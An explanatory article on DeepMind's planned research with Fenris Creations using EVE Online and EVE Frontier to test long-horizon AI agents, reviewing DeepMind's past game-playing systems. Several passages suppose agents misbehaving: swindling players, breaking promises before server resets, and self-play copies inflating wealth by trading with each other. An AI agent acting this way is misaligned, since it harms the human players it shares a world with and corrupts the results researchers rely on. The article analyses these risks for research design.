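# Google DeepMind's research partnership with the maker of EVE Online

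## The partnership, the two companies and the game

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, has chosen the computer game EVE Online for studying AI systems that act on their own over long periods. The game is a space simulation in which thousands of people have shared one universe since 2003. Its maker, the Icelandic studio Fenris Creations, announced a research partnership with DeepMind on 6 May 2026, and DeepMind set out its plan for the work on 21 August. By early December 2026 neither company had published a result from a DeepMind system playing the game.

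DeepMind has worked with games since it was founded in 2010, most famously with the Go program AlphaGo. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, designed games before he turned to AI research. Fenris was founded in 1997 and was called CCP Games until the day of the announcement. It is based in Reykjavík, with other studios in London and Shanghai, and reported more than $70 million in revenue for 2025.

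### From the May announcement to the August plan

In its May announcement, Fenris Creations (2026) said the partnership would study intelligence in complex, dynamic systems, including long-horizon planning, memory and continual learning. DeepMind would test its models under controlled conditions in an offline version of EVE Online running on a local server. The companies would also look for new kinds of gameplay that the technology makes possible. Fenris did not state the partnership's duration, its budget or the number of researchers.

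Fenris announced the same day that its senior management and a group of long-term investors had bought the studio from its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, in a deal worth $120 million. Google took a minority stake as part of that deal, while the research agreement is with DeepMind, according to a notice from the law firm Ashurst.

Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, the chief executive of Fenris, also wrote to the players that day, under his first name. In *A New Era* (Hilmar, 2026), he assured them that the initial research would run in controlled, offline versions of the game with no connection to Tranquility, the live server players use.

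Some press coverage went further than the companies, which have announced tests of DeepMind's models. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*, citing a Bloomberg report, said DeepMind would begin by studying player behaviour on isolated servers. Tom's Hardware made a similar claim in its title, *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions*. Neither the May announcement nor DeepMind's August post mentions training agents on records of what players did, and an offline copy of the game has no live players to watch.

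A week later Pétursson discussed the subject on stage with Adrian Bolton, a member of DeepMind's founding team, at Fanfest, the annual gathering of EVE players in Reykjavík. Iceland's President argued at the same event that virtual worlds reflect the real one and are therefore suited to exploring how to develop AI for good (Office of the President of Iceland, *Artificial intelligence, virtual worlds and human society*, 2026). Rock Paper Shotgun found the talk vague about concrete plans for EVE (*They have the biggest bullsh\*t detectors on the planet*, 2026). Pétursson was slightly more specific with the magazine Edge. He said that the AI first has to learn the basics of the game, which takes human newcomers a while too, and that he expects the collaboration to produce published papers (Garratt, *For all humanity*, 2026).

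On 7 August Fenris Creations (2026) appointed Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir as Senior Director, AI Partnerships. She is a former Icelandic minister of justice and of higher education, science and innovation. Her job is to bring AI laboratories other than DeepMind, as well as universities and policymakers, into a research initiative around EVE Frontier, a newer game from the same studio. In the week of her appointment, teams from Fenris and DeepMind held a two-day workshop to exchange ideas and find practical areas for further work.

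Two weeks later, DeepMind published its own account, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), which presents the partnership as the next step in fifteen years of games research. Alexandre Moufarek, a director at DeepMind, had already praised EVE in Pétursson's letter as a safe sandbox for testing general-purpose AI. The post is the fullest public statement of the research programme. It lists the capabilities DeepMind wants to study and the order of its test worlds, which starts with the offline copy and ends with the live EVE Online, if DeepMind uses the live game at all.

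### Agents and the four capabilities

The research concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by observing, acting and reacting to the result. One example is a system that is told to build a spaceship at a profit, then checks prices, buys materials, starts production and changes its plan when a price moves. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

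The environment is the world in which an agent acts and researchers test it, here a game. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a table of prices, and returns an action. The environment then changes, partly because of that action and partly because of everything else happening in it. In EVE, that includes whatever thousands of other players have done in the meantime, rather than one opponent's move as in chess.

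Most current agents run on large language models, which can take into account only a limited amount of text or other input at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit matters in a game that never stops. As a rough illustration, an agent that took in one 500-token observation a minute would accumulate 720,000 tokens a day and about 21.6 million in a month. A window of one million tokens would be full before the end of the second day. The agent would then have to drop or compress its earliest observations, which might include the name of a player who had cheated it.

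Moufarek and Bolton name four capabilities that they consider essential for the most advanced AI and that EVE demands of anyone who plays it well:

- Continual learning is the acquisition of new skills over time without the loss of earlier ones.
- Memory is information that an agent stores and can retrieve after it has left the context window.
- Long-horizon planning is the choice of actions whose results arrive only after many further steps, or much later. Moufarek and Bolton have weeks, months or even years in mind.
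- Multi-agent dynamics are the cooperation, competition, trade and conflict that arise when several agents or people share a world.

Memory and continual learning are different abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that has stored the fact that pirates wait at a certain crossing has a memory, but to show continual learning it would have to become better at slipping past pirates, for example, while still mining as well as it did before.

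Fenris did not include multi-agent dynamics among its examples in May. Multi-agent dynamics is also the capability that a bare offline copy of the game serves least well, because the copy contains nobody to trade or fight with. DeepMind would have to add more agents, scripted characters or invited people, and it has not announced which.

### What DeepMind and Fenris hope to gain

DeepMind sees the four capabilities as part of a larger effort to build systems that learn continuously from experience and get faster at learning as they go. In remarks relayed by Engadget, Bolton said DeepMind chose EVE because it requires skills that AI has not fully mastered, including long-term planning and continual learning. DeepMind's earlier successes were in games where the program had a clear objective and could train for as long as it needed. EVE sets no final objective, and its world keeps changing while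 a program learns.

Moufarek and Bolton also want to create new kinds of play, make games more accessible and more personal, and apply what they learn to real-world problems and scientific discovery. They cite as a precedent AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which they describe as an application of foundations laid in games. AlphaFold supports a modest version of their hope, since methods and experience carried over from Go to biology, but DeepMind still had to build and train a separate system for proteins. It gives no evidence either way about whether an agent that had learned to run a supply chain in EVE could run a real one.

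Pétursson is more interested in the people. In his statement for DeepMind's post, he hopes the work will help show how humans and AI can coexist in a virtual environment before society has to face the same questions in real life. Fenris Creations hypothesized in August that a persistent virtual world with real social and economic systems can serve as a proving ground for advanced AI before it becomes a greater part of daily life. The company contrasts such a world with short simulations that end and reset, in which an agent never has to live with its mistakes.

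Fenris also has a business interest in the research. It expects the work to help make EVE Frontier more engaging, through better computer-controlled characters, easier introductions for new players and faster testing. It also sees a new role for itself if the initiative succeeds, and Sigurbjörnsdóttir spoke of helping the company's partners make headway with regulators. A studio that hopes to attract AI laboratories has good reason to stress how closely its game resembles a society, but the resemblance is partial. EVE players compete for scarce goods, build institutions and hold grudges for years, but they play by choice, can leave whenever they like, and their characters wake up in a new body when killed. People take risks under those conditions that they would not take with their own savings, so an agent's record in EVE would need checking against behaviour elsewhere before anyone relied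 on it.

### How EVE Online works

EVE Online is a massively multiplayer game, in which large numbers of people play together over the internet. According to Tom's Hardware, about a quarter of a million people play each month. Each controls a pilot in New Eden, a region of space with thousands of star systems. Pilots travel between most of these systems through fixed gates, so distant systems take longer to reach and gates are good places for an ambush.

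EVE has a single shard, one copy of the world shared by all players, so everyone faces the same shortages and wars. Most online games of its size spread players across many parallel copies. EVE's world is also persistent, which means it keeps running and keeps its history when a player logs off. Market offers stay open overnight, factories finish their jobs, and an enemy fleet may arrive while the defenders are asleep.

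Players choose their own roles. They can mine asteroids, refine the ore, manufacture ships and equipment, haul cargo, trade, explore, and hunt computer-controlled pirates or one another. Payment is in ISK, the in-game currency. Players make most of the ships and equipment on sale, and supply and demand among them set the prices. Deceit is a recognised part of play. In his letter, Pétursson lists scams alongside friendships among the things that make up the game's universe.

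Few players get far alone, so they form corporations, which are player-run organisations with leaders, shared property and shared funds. Corporations join together in alliances. In the central regions of New Eden, a computer-controlled police force punishes unprovoked attacks, though only after they have begun. The outer regions have no police, and there the larger alliances claim star systems, build stations, exploit local resources and defend their territory against rivals. Holding territory depends largely on organisation, because somebody has to recruit pilots, pay for their replacement ships, negotiate with neighbours and make sure that enough people are awake at the right time.

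All this matters because losses last. The owner of a destroyed ship has to buy or build another, though the pilot survives as a clone with the same name and reputation. Fenris Creations contrasts EVE, where "mistakes stay made, debts stay owed", with chess and Go, where the board is cleared after every game. New players get some protection. Bleeding Cool's *EVE Online*, a preview of the expansion that Fenris scheduled for 10 November 2026, describes a starter region, Exordium, where players cannot fight each other and beginners can fly thirteen free ships without risking their own ISK. The free ships cannot leave the region, so players who want to see the rest of New Eden have to buy a ship and accept that somebody may destroy it.

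### One ship from ore to wreck

The life of a single ship shows how these activities are connected. The example is illustrative and its prices are invented, but each step is an ordinary part of the game.

A miner flies to an asteroid belt and fills her ship's hold with ore. Back at a station, she refines it into minerals, the raw materials for manufacturing. The most common ore, veldspar, yields tritanium, which is used in nearly every ship's hull. She doesn't want to run a factory, so she sells the minerals on the market to a manufacturer who has posted an offer to buy them.

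The manufacturer owns a blueprint for a cruiser, a mid-sized warship. The blueprint specifies which minerals he needs and how many of each. He buys them from this miner and several others for 9 million ISK, starts the job and waits some hours for the factory to finish. He then pays a hauler 500,000 ISK to carry the cruiser to one of the big trading centres, where his customers are. Fees and taxes come to another million. His costs total 10.5 million, so he makes a profit of 1.5 million if he sells the ship for 12 million.

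Events outside his factory can change each of those figures. Pirates may destroy the hauler at a gate. A rival may list the same cruiser for 11 million while his is still on its way, which would leave him a profit of only 500,000. If mineral prices rise by a fifth before he buys, his costs go up by 1.8 million and he loses 300,000.

The cruiser sells to a pilot whose alliance is at war. She fits it with guns and armour made by other players, joins a fleet and loses the ship in a battle over a star system. Insurance covers part of the price. Some of her equipment survives in the wreck, and the winning side picks it up. The hull has left the economy for good, but most of the ISK she paid for it is still in circulation, in the accounts of the manufacturer, the hauler and the miners.

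The loss also increases demand along the supply chain. The pilot needs another cruiser, and so do the others who lost theirs. Stocks at the trading centre shrink, the price rises, and manufacturers buy more minerals. The miner's ore is then worth more than it was last week, possibly because of a war between people she has never heard of. Industry depends on these losses, because without them the market would fill up and most of the industry would have nothing to do. The war also depends on mining, since it would stop once the hangars were empty.

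Even building cruisers at a profit therefore requires much of what is on DeepMind's list. An agent has to buy materials before it knows the selling price, remember which routes and trading partners have proved unreliable, and guess what alliances will do next. Actions can also have consequences months later. In the campaigns that Bleeding Cool describes, players who mine, explore or fight for one of the game's four empires from November gather materials for its war effort. Their deliveries unlock advantages in certain star systems from 5 January 2027, before a battle between the four empires later that month and a further conflict in February.

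### EVE Vanguard and EVE Frontier

The partnership also covers two younger games set in the same fictional universe. EVE Vanguard is a first-person shooter in which players fight on the ground, gather loot and try to get out alive with it. Moufarek and Bolton value it because an agent must make decisions in fractions of a second. EVE Frontier is a survival game in which players can program certain structures, called Smart Assemblies, so an agent may face rules that differ from those it learned.

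Vanguard and Frontier are both unfinished. Fenris planned to open a permanent paid test version of Vanguard on 10 November 2026 and bring the game to Steam in the third quarter of 2027, according to Gamers.at's *EVE Vanguard eröffnet am 10. November den dauerhaften Alpha-Zugang*. Frontier is moving into an open beta. Fenris has already tried out AI pilots there, and EVE Frontier's news item *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* covers a 320 km race they flew in.

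On 30 November 2026 Fenris announced that it was cutting jobs in Reykjavík and had proposed cuts in London, as reported by Kaser (2026) in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*. It did not say how many people would lose their jobs. In May the company had said that the change of ownership would involve no layoffs. A community manager told players that the cuts fell mainly on Frontier and Vanguard and only slightly affected the EVE Online team, and Fenris said that all three games would continue. The offline work with DeepMind depends on EVE Online, so the cuts threaten it least. Frontier, where DeepMind plans to study how people and agents live side by side, now has a smaller team.

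## The three planned stages, from an offline copy to live players

DeepMind plans to begin in the offline copy of EVE Online. Its agents would then move to EVE Frontier, where they would share a world with people. Moufarek and Bolton write that, as a last step, DeepMind would consider the live EVE Online and EVE Vanguard only once capabilities are "mature". At each step researchers would have less control over the experiment and see more real human behaviour, and a badly behaved agent could hurt more people.

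The idea predates the partnership. In PocketGamer.biz's *In the Hot Seat* (2026), Pétursson recalls discussing an "AlphaEve" with Hassabis in early 2017, when it was far from feasible. He now argues it is better to confine agents to "arguably human environments" than to let them "run loose in reality". DeepMind was already using the offline build by the time of the interview in September.

### What researchers can do with an offline copy

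An offline copy gives researchers control over the starting conditions, the population and possibly the clock. They can also save the state of the universe and return to it repeatedly. To test whether memory helps a trading agent, they could start forty runs from the same saved moment, let the agent keep notes in twenty of them, and compare its wealth in ISK after a month of game time. With enough runs to average out luck, any difference would come from the notes. Researchers couldn't run this comparison on Tranquility because it has only one history.

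Researchers can also log every purchase, jump and lost ship and compare the log with the agent's own notes, which would help them find the cause of a failure. For example, an agent that lost money because it forgot a price needs a different fix from one that remembered the price but planned badly.

Controlling the clock is more complicated. At normal speed, a plan that takes a year of game time takes a year to test. If the copy ran fifty times faster, the test would take just over a week, but the model behind the agent would not make decisions any faster. If it needed ten seconds to decide, more than eight minutes of game time would pass before it acted, long enough to lose a ship. Researchers could pause the world during each decision, since no other players would be waiting, but that would make the game easier than the one people play. EVE's servers already slow the game to as little as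 a tenth of normal speed during the largest battles. Speeding it up is harder because the computers then have to process everything else in the universe faster as well.

No player can lose a ship or any ISK in the offline copy, so the only obvious risk to players is to their privacy. If the copy contains real characters' names, messages or trading histories, the players who own those characters have an interest in who reads that data. DeepMind has not specified what data the copy holds.

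### A universe without players

Most of what makes EVE difficult comes from its players, and an offline copy has none. An agent alone there could still learn to fly, mine, refine and fight computer-controlled pirates. It could plan its pilot's skill training, which takes from minutes to weeks of real time, and build a cruiser like the one in the earlier example. But there would be no players to buy the cruiser, ambush the hauler carrying it or start a war that creates demand for more.

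An empty copy may be enough for the basics, which Pétursson told Garratt the AI has to learn first. It is not enough for studying trade or diplomacy, so DeepMind will have to populate it at some point. It could do so in at least four ways. The companies have reported no trials of any of them, so the comparison that follows is based on how the game works and uses invented figures.

Scripted characters are the cheapest. They follow fixed instructions, so researchers know exactly what they will do and can repeat a run without variation. But an agent that learns will learn the script. Suppose a scripted buyer always pays 12 million ISK for a cruiser that costs the agent 10.5 million. The agent can build a thousand cruisers, earn 1.5 billion ISK and learn that demand never runs out. The researchers could improve the script so that the buyer offers 2 per cent less after every purchase. The agent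 would then make money on seven cruisers and lose about 80,000 ISK on the eighth. It might learn to stop at seven, but that limit comes from the script, so learning it would be useless for dealing with human buyers.

A population of AI agents would react to one another, so prices would move for reasons no programmer had specified. DeepMind has long used a related method, self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Moufarek and Bolton recall that AlphaGo Zero used it to surpass every earlier version of the Go program without learning from human games. Self-play suits Go because a strong move is strong whoever plays it, but in EVE the value of an action depends on how the others behave. An agent trained among copies of itself could become very good at dealing with them without learning to deal with human players. The copies would probably share habits, so they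 might all mine the same ore and ruin its price, or all trust a stranger whom an experienced player would have avoided.

Scale is also a problem here. In the earlier illustration, a single agent took in 720,000 tokens of observations a day. A thousand such agents would take in 720 million a day, but would equal only 0.4 per cent of the number of people who play EVE in a month.

Employees or invited testers would bring real human judgement and could agree to take part, but they could not reproduce the society of the live game. The Nosy Gamer (2026), in *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks*, found in company filings that Fenris's Icelandic parent company had 165 employees at the end of 2025. Even if all of them played during working hours, the market would be empty every night. They would also know that the researchers might delete everything at the end, so few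 of them would defend a space station as stubbornly as an alliance that has owned one for years. The game would also have to run at normal speed once people took part.

Records of past play come closest to what people really did, including their mistakes. Pétursson values this material highly and points to about 5,200 papers on Google Scholar that refer to EVE. But the players in a replay cannot respond to the agent. If the agent offers its cruiser for 11.9 million ISK and takes a sale from a player who was asking 12 million, that player keeps asking 12 million in the replay, even though the real player might have cut his price the next morning. The longer the agent acts, the less realistic the replay becomes. DeepMind could instead use the records to train a model that imitates players and responds to the agent. The model would be least reliable in situations that the records do not contain,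 such as the arrival of capable AI traders. Using the records would also raise questions of permission.

A mixture would probably work better than any of these alone. For example, scripts could handle the bulk trade in minerals, AI agents could run rival companies, and a few dozen people could handle negotiations. Fenris could check the mixture against its own figures from Tranquility, such as how much prices move in a week, how many ships players lose and how long new corporations survive. If mineral prices typically moved by 5 per cent a week on Tranquility and by 40 per cent in the copy, an agent's trading profits in the copy would mean little. If the figures matched, the profits would be better evidence, but only about trading, because an economy can have realistic prices without containing anyone who would spend two years gaining a corporation's trust in order to rob it.

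DeepMind has not disclosed how fast the copy runs, how many agents or characters it contains, which models play, or how long this stage will last. It has also not published a test that an agent must pass before it moves on to EVE Frontier.

### EVE Frontier and its programmable structures

Moufarek and Bolton want to use EVE Frontier to study how agents and people interact in a persistent world with no fixed goal. In the game, players wake up in a ruined galaxy full of hostile drones, where they have to find resources and keep their ships running. Paying supporters can play an early version called Founder Access.

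Its most unusual feature is the programmable Smart Assembly. A player places a stargate or storage unit in space and decides how it works. games.ch's *EVE Frontier × Sui 2026-Hackathon* describes options ranging from simple settings to programs that control access or add whole new systems to the game. The programs run on Sui, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. More than 800 people entered a three-week competition to build things this way. The second-placed project, Blood Contract, lets a player put a bounty on a target and pays the hunter automatically, so the hunter does not have to rely on the client's honesty.

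A bounty system can make an agent's past experience misleading. Suppose an agent has hauled ore safely along a quiet route for a month because nobody gained much by attacking it. If a competitor then places a bounty on it, the route becomes dangerous, even though its ship and the map haven't changed.

A gate's owner might cause similar trouble by letting everyone through on Monday, admitting only her allies on Tuesday and charging a toll from Wednesday. An agent that assumes the gate is still open will plan a journey it cannot make, but checking every gate every time will waste hours. A competent agent would have to judge which rules are likely to change and who has a reason to change them.

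Measurement is easier in Frontier than in most live games, because anyone can read the game's data layer and follow the state of the universe with outside software. Independent researchers could therefore check some results. Researchers would have much weaker control over the game's conditions. They could choose how many agents to send in, restrict what the agents do and withdraw them, but they could not keep the rest of the game unchanged because, as Pétursson told Garratt, outsiders can add features without asking the studio.

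They would also lose the clean comparison that the offline copy allows. If ten agents with memory and ten without it trade in the same market, the better traders will change the prices the others face. Part of the measured difference would come from the groups affecting each other. Researchers could keep the groups in distant regions, but those regions would have different players.

The order of the plan would make a drop in performance hard to explain, because an agent that moves from the offline copy to Frontier meets human players and a different game at the same time. Suppose it scores 80 out of 100 on some measure in offline EVE Online and 50 on a comparable measure in Frontier. The drop could come from the players or from the unfamiliar rules. A trial in an empty copy of Frontier would help to separate the two. If the agent scored 75 there, the new game would account for 5 of the 30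 lost points and the live world for the other 25. DeepMind has not announced such a trial. Coping with new rules is one of the abilities it wants to test, but the trial would still show whether the agent had more trouble with the rules or with the live world.

### Who could lose something in Frontier

Frontier's players can lose ships, stock and many hours of work to an agent. An agent can harm them even without attacking or cheating anyone, because it never needs to sleep. A hundred agents mining around the clock would put in 16,800 hours a week, as many as 1,680 people playing ten hours each. In a game that has not yet fully launched, that could be a large share of all mining. Ore prices would fall, and players who enjoy mining for a living would no longer profit from it.

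Real money may also be involved. In EVE Online, Fenris forbids players to sell the in-game currency for cash, although they have done so since the game's first day. Pétursson wants to allow that trade in Frontier. At the time of his September interview, Frontier ran on a testnet, a trial version of the blockchain whose tokens are not meant to have monetary value. If agents arrive after real trading has begun, an agent that outwits a player could cost that person money, so the same bargaining experiment would need stricter safeguards than it would before real trading begins.

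The two companies have also not announced whether players will be able to tell which pilots are agents. Labels would affect the results, since people may attack a pilot they know is an agent for sport or refuse to trade with it. Without labels, players would not know when they were part of an experiment.

### Server resets and research on persistence

Frontier is currently less permanent than the word "persistent" suggests. Fenris announced that Cycle 6, an update called Sanctuary due to start on 25 June 2026, would include a complete reset of the game servers, with new and returning players starting on equal terms, according to games.ch. The studio develops the game in such cycles, adding new features to the shared galaxy and refining them with the Founder Access players, according to Bleeding Cool's *EVE FanFest 2026 Reveals Multiple New Additions Across The Board* (2026).

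Resets are normal in an unfinished game, and it would be hard to introduce modular ships, as Cycle 6 did, while keeping every old ship. But resets are hard to reconcile with the case for using Frontier in research. Six weeks after the scheduled reset, Fenris Creations was promoting the game as an alternative to relying on simulations that "end and reset". A study of how an agent deals with the lasting effects of its mistakes can continue only until the next reset, while DeepMind is interested in plans that run for months or years.

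An announced reset also changes behaviour before it happens. Suppose a player owes another 100 units of fuel and gains 30 units a week from their continued dealings. A year before the reset, cheating would end a relationship worth far more than the debt. Three weeks before, the relationship is worth only 90 units, so the player gains more by keeping the fuel. Game theorists call this an end-game effect. An agent that had always kept its promises might start breaking them in the last weeks of a cycle, and researchers who ignored the reset date could wrongly conclude that its character had changed.

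After a reset, players still remember who helped them and who robbed them, and an agent can too if researchers preserve its notes. A reset is therefore a useful test of whether an agent understands which of its notes still apply. The agent should keep a note that a certain player breaks agreements, but discard a note that a storage unit contains 400 units of ore, which is now false. To study debts, institutions or reputations over a year or more, however, DeepMind would have to wait for the finished game or get Fenris to promise a long period without resets.

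### Fenris's own research initiative and the AI pilots

Fenris is preparing a research initiative in Frontier that goes beyond its work with DeepMind. Sigurbjörnsdóttir, the former minister who leads it, has begun talks with other leading AI laboratories, academic researchers, AI safety institutes and regulators, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*. She plans to open the initiative more widely in the coming months. Fenris had not named any of these organisations when it appointed her in August.

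The studio wants to observe autonomous agents in Frontier's live world as they set their own goals, respond to change and make coherent decisions over long periods. The research will also examine how agents handle judgement, negotiation and other people's intentions, and whether repeated dealings with humans and other agents improve those skills. Sigurbjörnsdóttir argues that the work matters because policymakers badly need evidence of how these systems behave. That is a reasonable case for a shared testing ground, since a regulator learns more from seeing several companies' agents in the same world than from each company's account of its own.

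Laboratories sharing one world would also complicate each other's experiments. If DeepMind's agents did worse in October than in September, the reason might be a stronger competitor from another company. Researchers would need to know which agents were present and when a laboratory had replaced its model. Safety institutes would need the freedom to publish results that embarrass a paying partner. Fenris's August announcement contains no rules on data access or publication.

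The studio has already tried AI pilots in the game, in a 320 km race. EVE Frontier presents the race as a test of whether a machine can "actually fly the Frontier". Flying is a necessary first skill, but a race tests few of the abilities that the later research is about. Even at only 100 metres a second, a ship would finish in less than an hour. The pilot has to steer and perhaps avoid obstacles, but it doesn't have to remember events from the previous week, judge a trading partner or choose its own goals.

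### The job cuts and the plans for 2027

Fenris cut staff twice in November 2026, and both rounds affected the team behind Frontier. It announced the first on 5 November. Kerr (2026) reports in *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London* that the company at the time described these cuts as specific to Frontier and separate from any wider restructuring. Wider cuts followed on 30 November.

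Fenris's public statement gave no figures, but Eyrún Jónsdóttir, one of its managing directors, gave some to the Icelandic press. Fenris was cutting 25 jobs in Iceland, on top of nine full-time positions cut from the Frontier team at the beginning of the month, according to a report by the national broadcaster RÚV that The Nosy Gamer quotes in English. The 25 come from across the company and equal about 15 per cent of its Icelandic workforce at the end of 2025. The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026) notes that some shared departments that support all three games also lost staff. Fenris has not decided how many jobs to cut in London, where it is still consulting employees.

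Fenris maintains that its plans for 2027 are on track, with Frontier moving into an open beta and then a full launch. Pétursson said in May that the game has its own financing, which gives it some protection if EVE Online earns less. That financing evidently does not protect the jobs of the people who make the game.

The cuts do not stop DeepMind's research in Frontier, though they could delay it. A small team that is also preparing a launch may put off connecting the agents to the game, monitoring them and dealing with players who feel cheated by them. The launch also affects when the research would be most useful. Afterwards, Frontier should have more players to study, a more lasting history and possibly fewer resets, but an agent's mistakes will do more harm to the players around it and to the studio's reputation.

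### The live games

EVE Online and EVE Vanguard come last, and DeepMind has not committed to using them. The purpose would then shift to what Moufarek and Bolton call "enriching human play", so the important measurements would be whether people enjoy the game more, stay longer and complain less. An agent could succeed scientifically in Frontier but fail in EVE Online if players didn't want it there.

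A Gemini-based system called Aura Guidance already helps new EVE pilots by drawing on other players' questions and answers. It gives advice but does not fly ships or trade, so it is not the kind of agent the research concerns.

DeepMind has not defined "mature" or said who would decide when an agent qualifies. The word could mean that an agent plays well, or that people can safely share a world with it. These meanings differ greatly in EVE, whose rules permit many kinds of fraud. An agent could be highly capable because it is an excellent swindler, and that would be a good reason not to go ahead. A convincing standard would therefore include limits on behaviour as well as a test of skill. For example, DeepMind could require that an agent spend a year in Frontier without breaking its restrictions, and that the researchers show they can remove it quickly.

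Researchers would have the least control at this stage. Fenris could confine agents to a few roles, such as training newcomers or commanding computer-controlled enemies, and could switch them off, but it could not easily undo what they had done. If an agent bankrupted an alliance over three months, the alliance's members would lose years of work, and the players who traded with them would also be affected. Restoring an earlier copy of the universe would reverse the damage but also erase three months of everybody else's play.

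Vanguard presents a different problem. In a shooter, an agent that aims faster than any person ruins the match for the other players, so DeepMind would have to slow its agents to human reaction times. A team of agents that won too often could also help decide a war in EVE Online. The Escapist reports that a feature scheduled for the second quarter of 2027 would let Vanguard players support one of the empires fighting there.

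Fenris would also have to revise its rule against using software to play EVE Online automatically. It bans players who do this because automated miners and traders take income from people who do the work by hand. Players would want to know why an agent from a company that owns part of the studio should be allowed to do something that would get them banned.

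## Setting goals and scores in a game with no end

DeepMind needs a way to tell whether an agent is doing well in EVE, but by early December 2026 it had published no scoring method. Its best-known successes came in games with scores and set rules. Moufarek and Bolton remark that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books". They list the capabilities they want to study but don't say how they would measure them.

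Those successes relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The designers decide what earns reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour increases it, even if they did not intend that behaviour.

### The Deep Q-Network and the Atari score

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Two years later, DeepMind extended the work to 49 games. The network received only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, it estimated how many points would follow. It usually chose the move with the highest estimate, occasionally tried a random one, and corrected its estimates based on the points it then scored.

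DeepMind gave the system a reward of +1 for any gain in the game's score and −1 for any loss, regardless of size. The system practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. Across the 49 games, it performed comparably to a professional games tester. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and cleared the bricks.

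DeepMind used the same design and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A few games also remained difficult, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN almost never got that far by chance, so it had nothing to learn from.

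### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It had first learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of the creators of AlphaGo Zero, as saying that during 40 days of training the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

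AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was given the rules and started with random moves. Before each move, it explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and predicted the result. It received a reward only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so capturing a queen earned nothing in itself. After each game, the program adjusted the network to predict results more accurately and to favour the moves its search had preferred.

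AlphaZero's training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess training ran for nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, at about 1,360 games a second. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo in 90 games out of 100 and a version of AlphaGo Zero in 60.

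Self-play has the advantage that the opponent improves along with the learner. It also works well when the reward makes one side's win the other's loss, because two copies of the learner then cannot both gain by helping each other. If they were instead rewarded for their wealth in EVE, they could sell each other the same ship at ever higher prices.

### AlphaStar's human replays and its league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build economies and armies at the same time, without seeing most of what the other is doing. A match lasts around ten minutes. A program that started with random actions would be very unlikely to build an air force and use it well, because that takes thousands of steps in a sensible order.

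In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained their system, AlphaStar, to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded matches by people in the top 22 per cent. This imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. They then used reinforcement learning, again with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some agents also received extra reward for following a strategy drawn at random from the human matches, which kept them from all settling on the same style.

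In StarCraft, a program trained by ordinary self-play may keep changing strategy without getting any better, because strategy A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. DeepMind dealt with this by training a league of agents. The main agents had to do well against current and past members of the league, while other agents, called exploiters, specialised in finding weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each playing 16,000 matches at once. The final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server, playing on the same maps and under the same conditions as people, according to Google DeepMind (2019).

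AlphaStar's human opponents did not know who they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test how well the system would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. In EVE, a rival might have months to study an agent that uses the same name every day.

### Why these methods do not carry over directly

All these systems had a clear score, games that ended, and a simulator that DeepMind could restart and run in many copies. EVE only partly meets the last condition and barely meets the first two.

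The game displays each player's ISK balance, but players can't win by reaching a certain balance. A pirate may be proud of a month in which she lost money, and an alliance may spend a fortune defending a station to protect its own reputation. Researchers would have to choose a goal that many good players do not share.

The lack of an ending makes it harder to work out which actions deserve credit. A StarCraft match ends with a result that reflects everything the program did in the past ten minutes. In EVE, an agent may lose a station in June because it broke a promise in January, with many thousands of unrelated actions in between. Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, makes learning easier but could lead the agent to ignore a loss that is five months away.

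Researchers could impose an end, as AlphaZero's designers did when they stopped overlong chess games and counted them as draws. That worked because chess games nearly always end on their own, whereas researchers would have to cut off every run in EVE. If they measured wealth after exactly one year, an agent would gain nothing by building a factory that pays for itself in month thirteen, and the end-game effect of Frontier's server resets would return in the final weeks. Keeping the date secret would reduce that effect, but the agent would still have no reason to plan beyond the last possible date.

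The offline copy can restart from a saved moment, as AlphaZero could set up a new board, but it cannot complete practice runs nearly as quickly as AlphaZero did. If a run covered a month of game time and the copy ran fifty times faster than the live game, each run would take 14.4 hours. Even if DeepMind operated 5,000 copies at once, 44 million runs would take more than 14 years.

An agent built on a large language model would need far fewer runs than that, because it starts with broad general knowledge and can read a guide to mining. AlphaStar got a similar head start from replays. But a guide helps less with decisions whose results depend on what other players do over the next three months, and no published experiment shows how much practice an agent would need to make them well.

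### Paper wealth and real wealth

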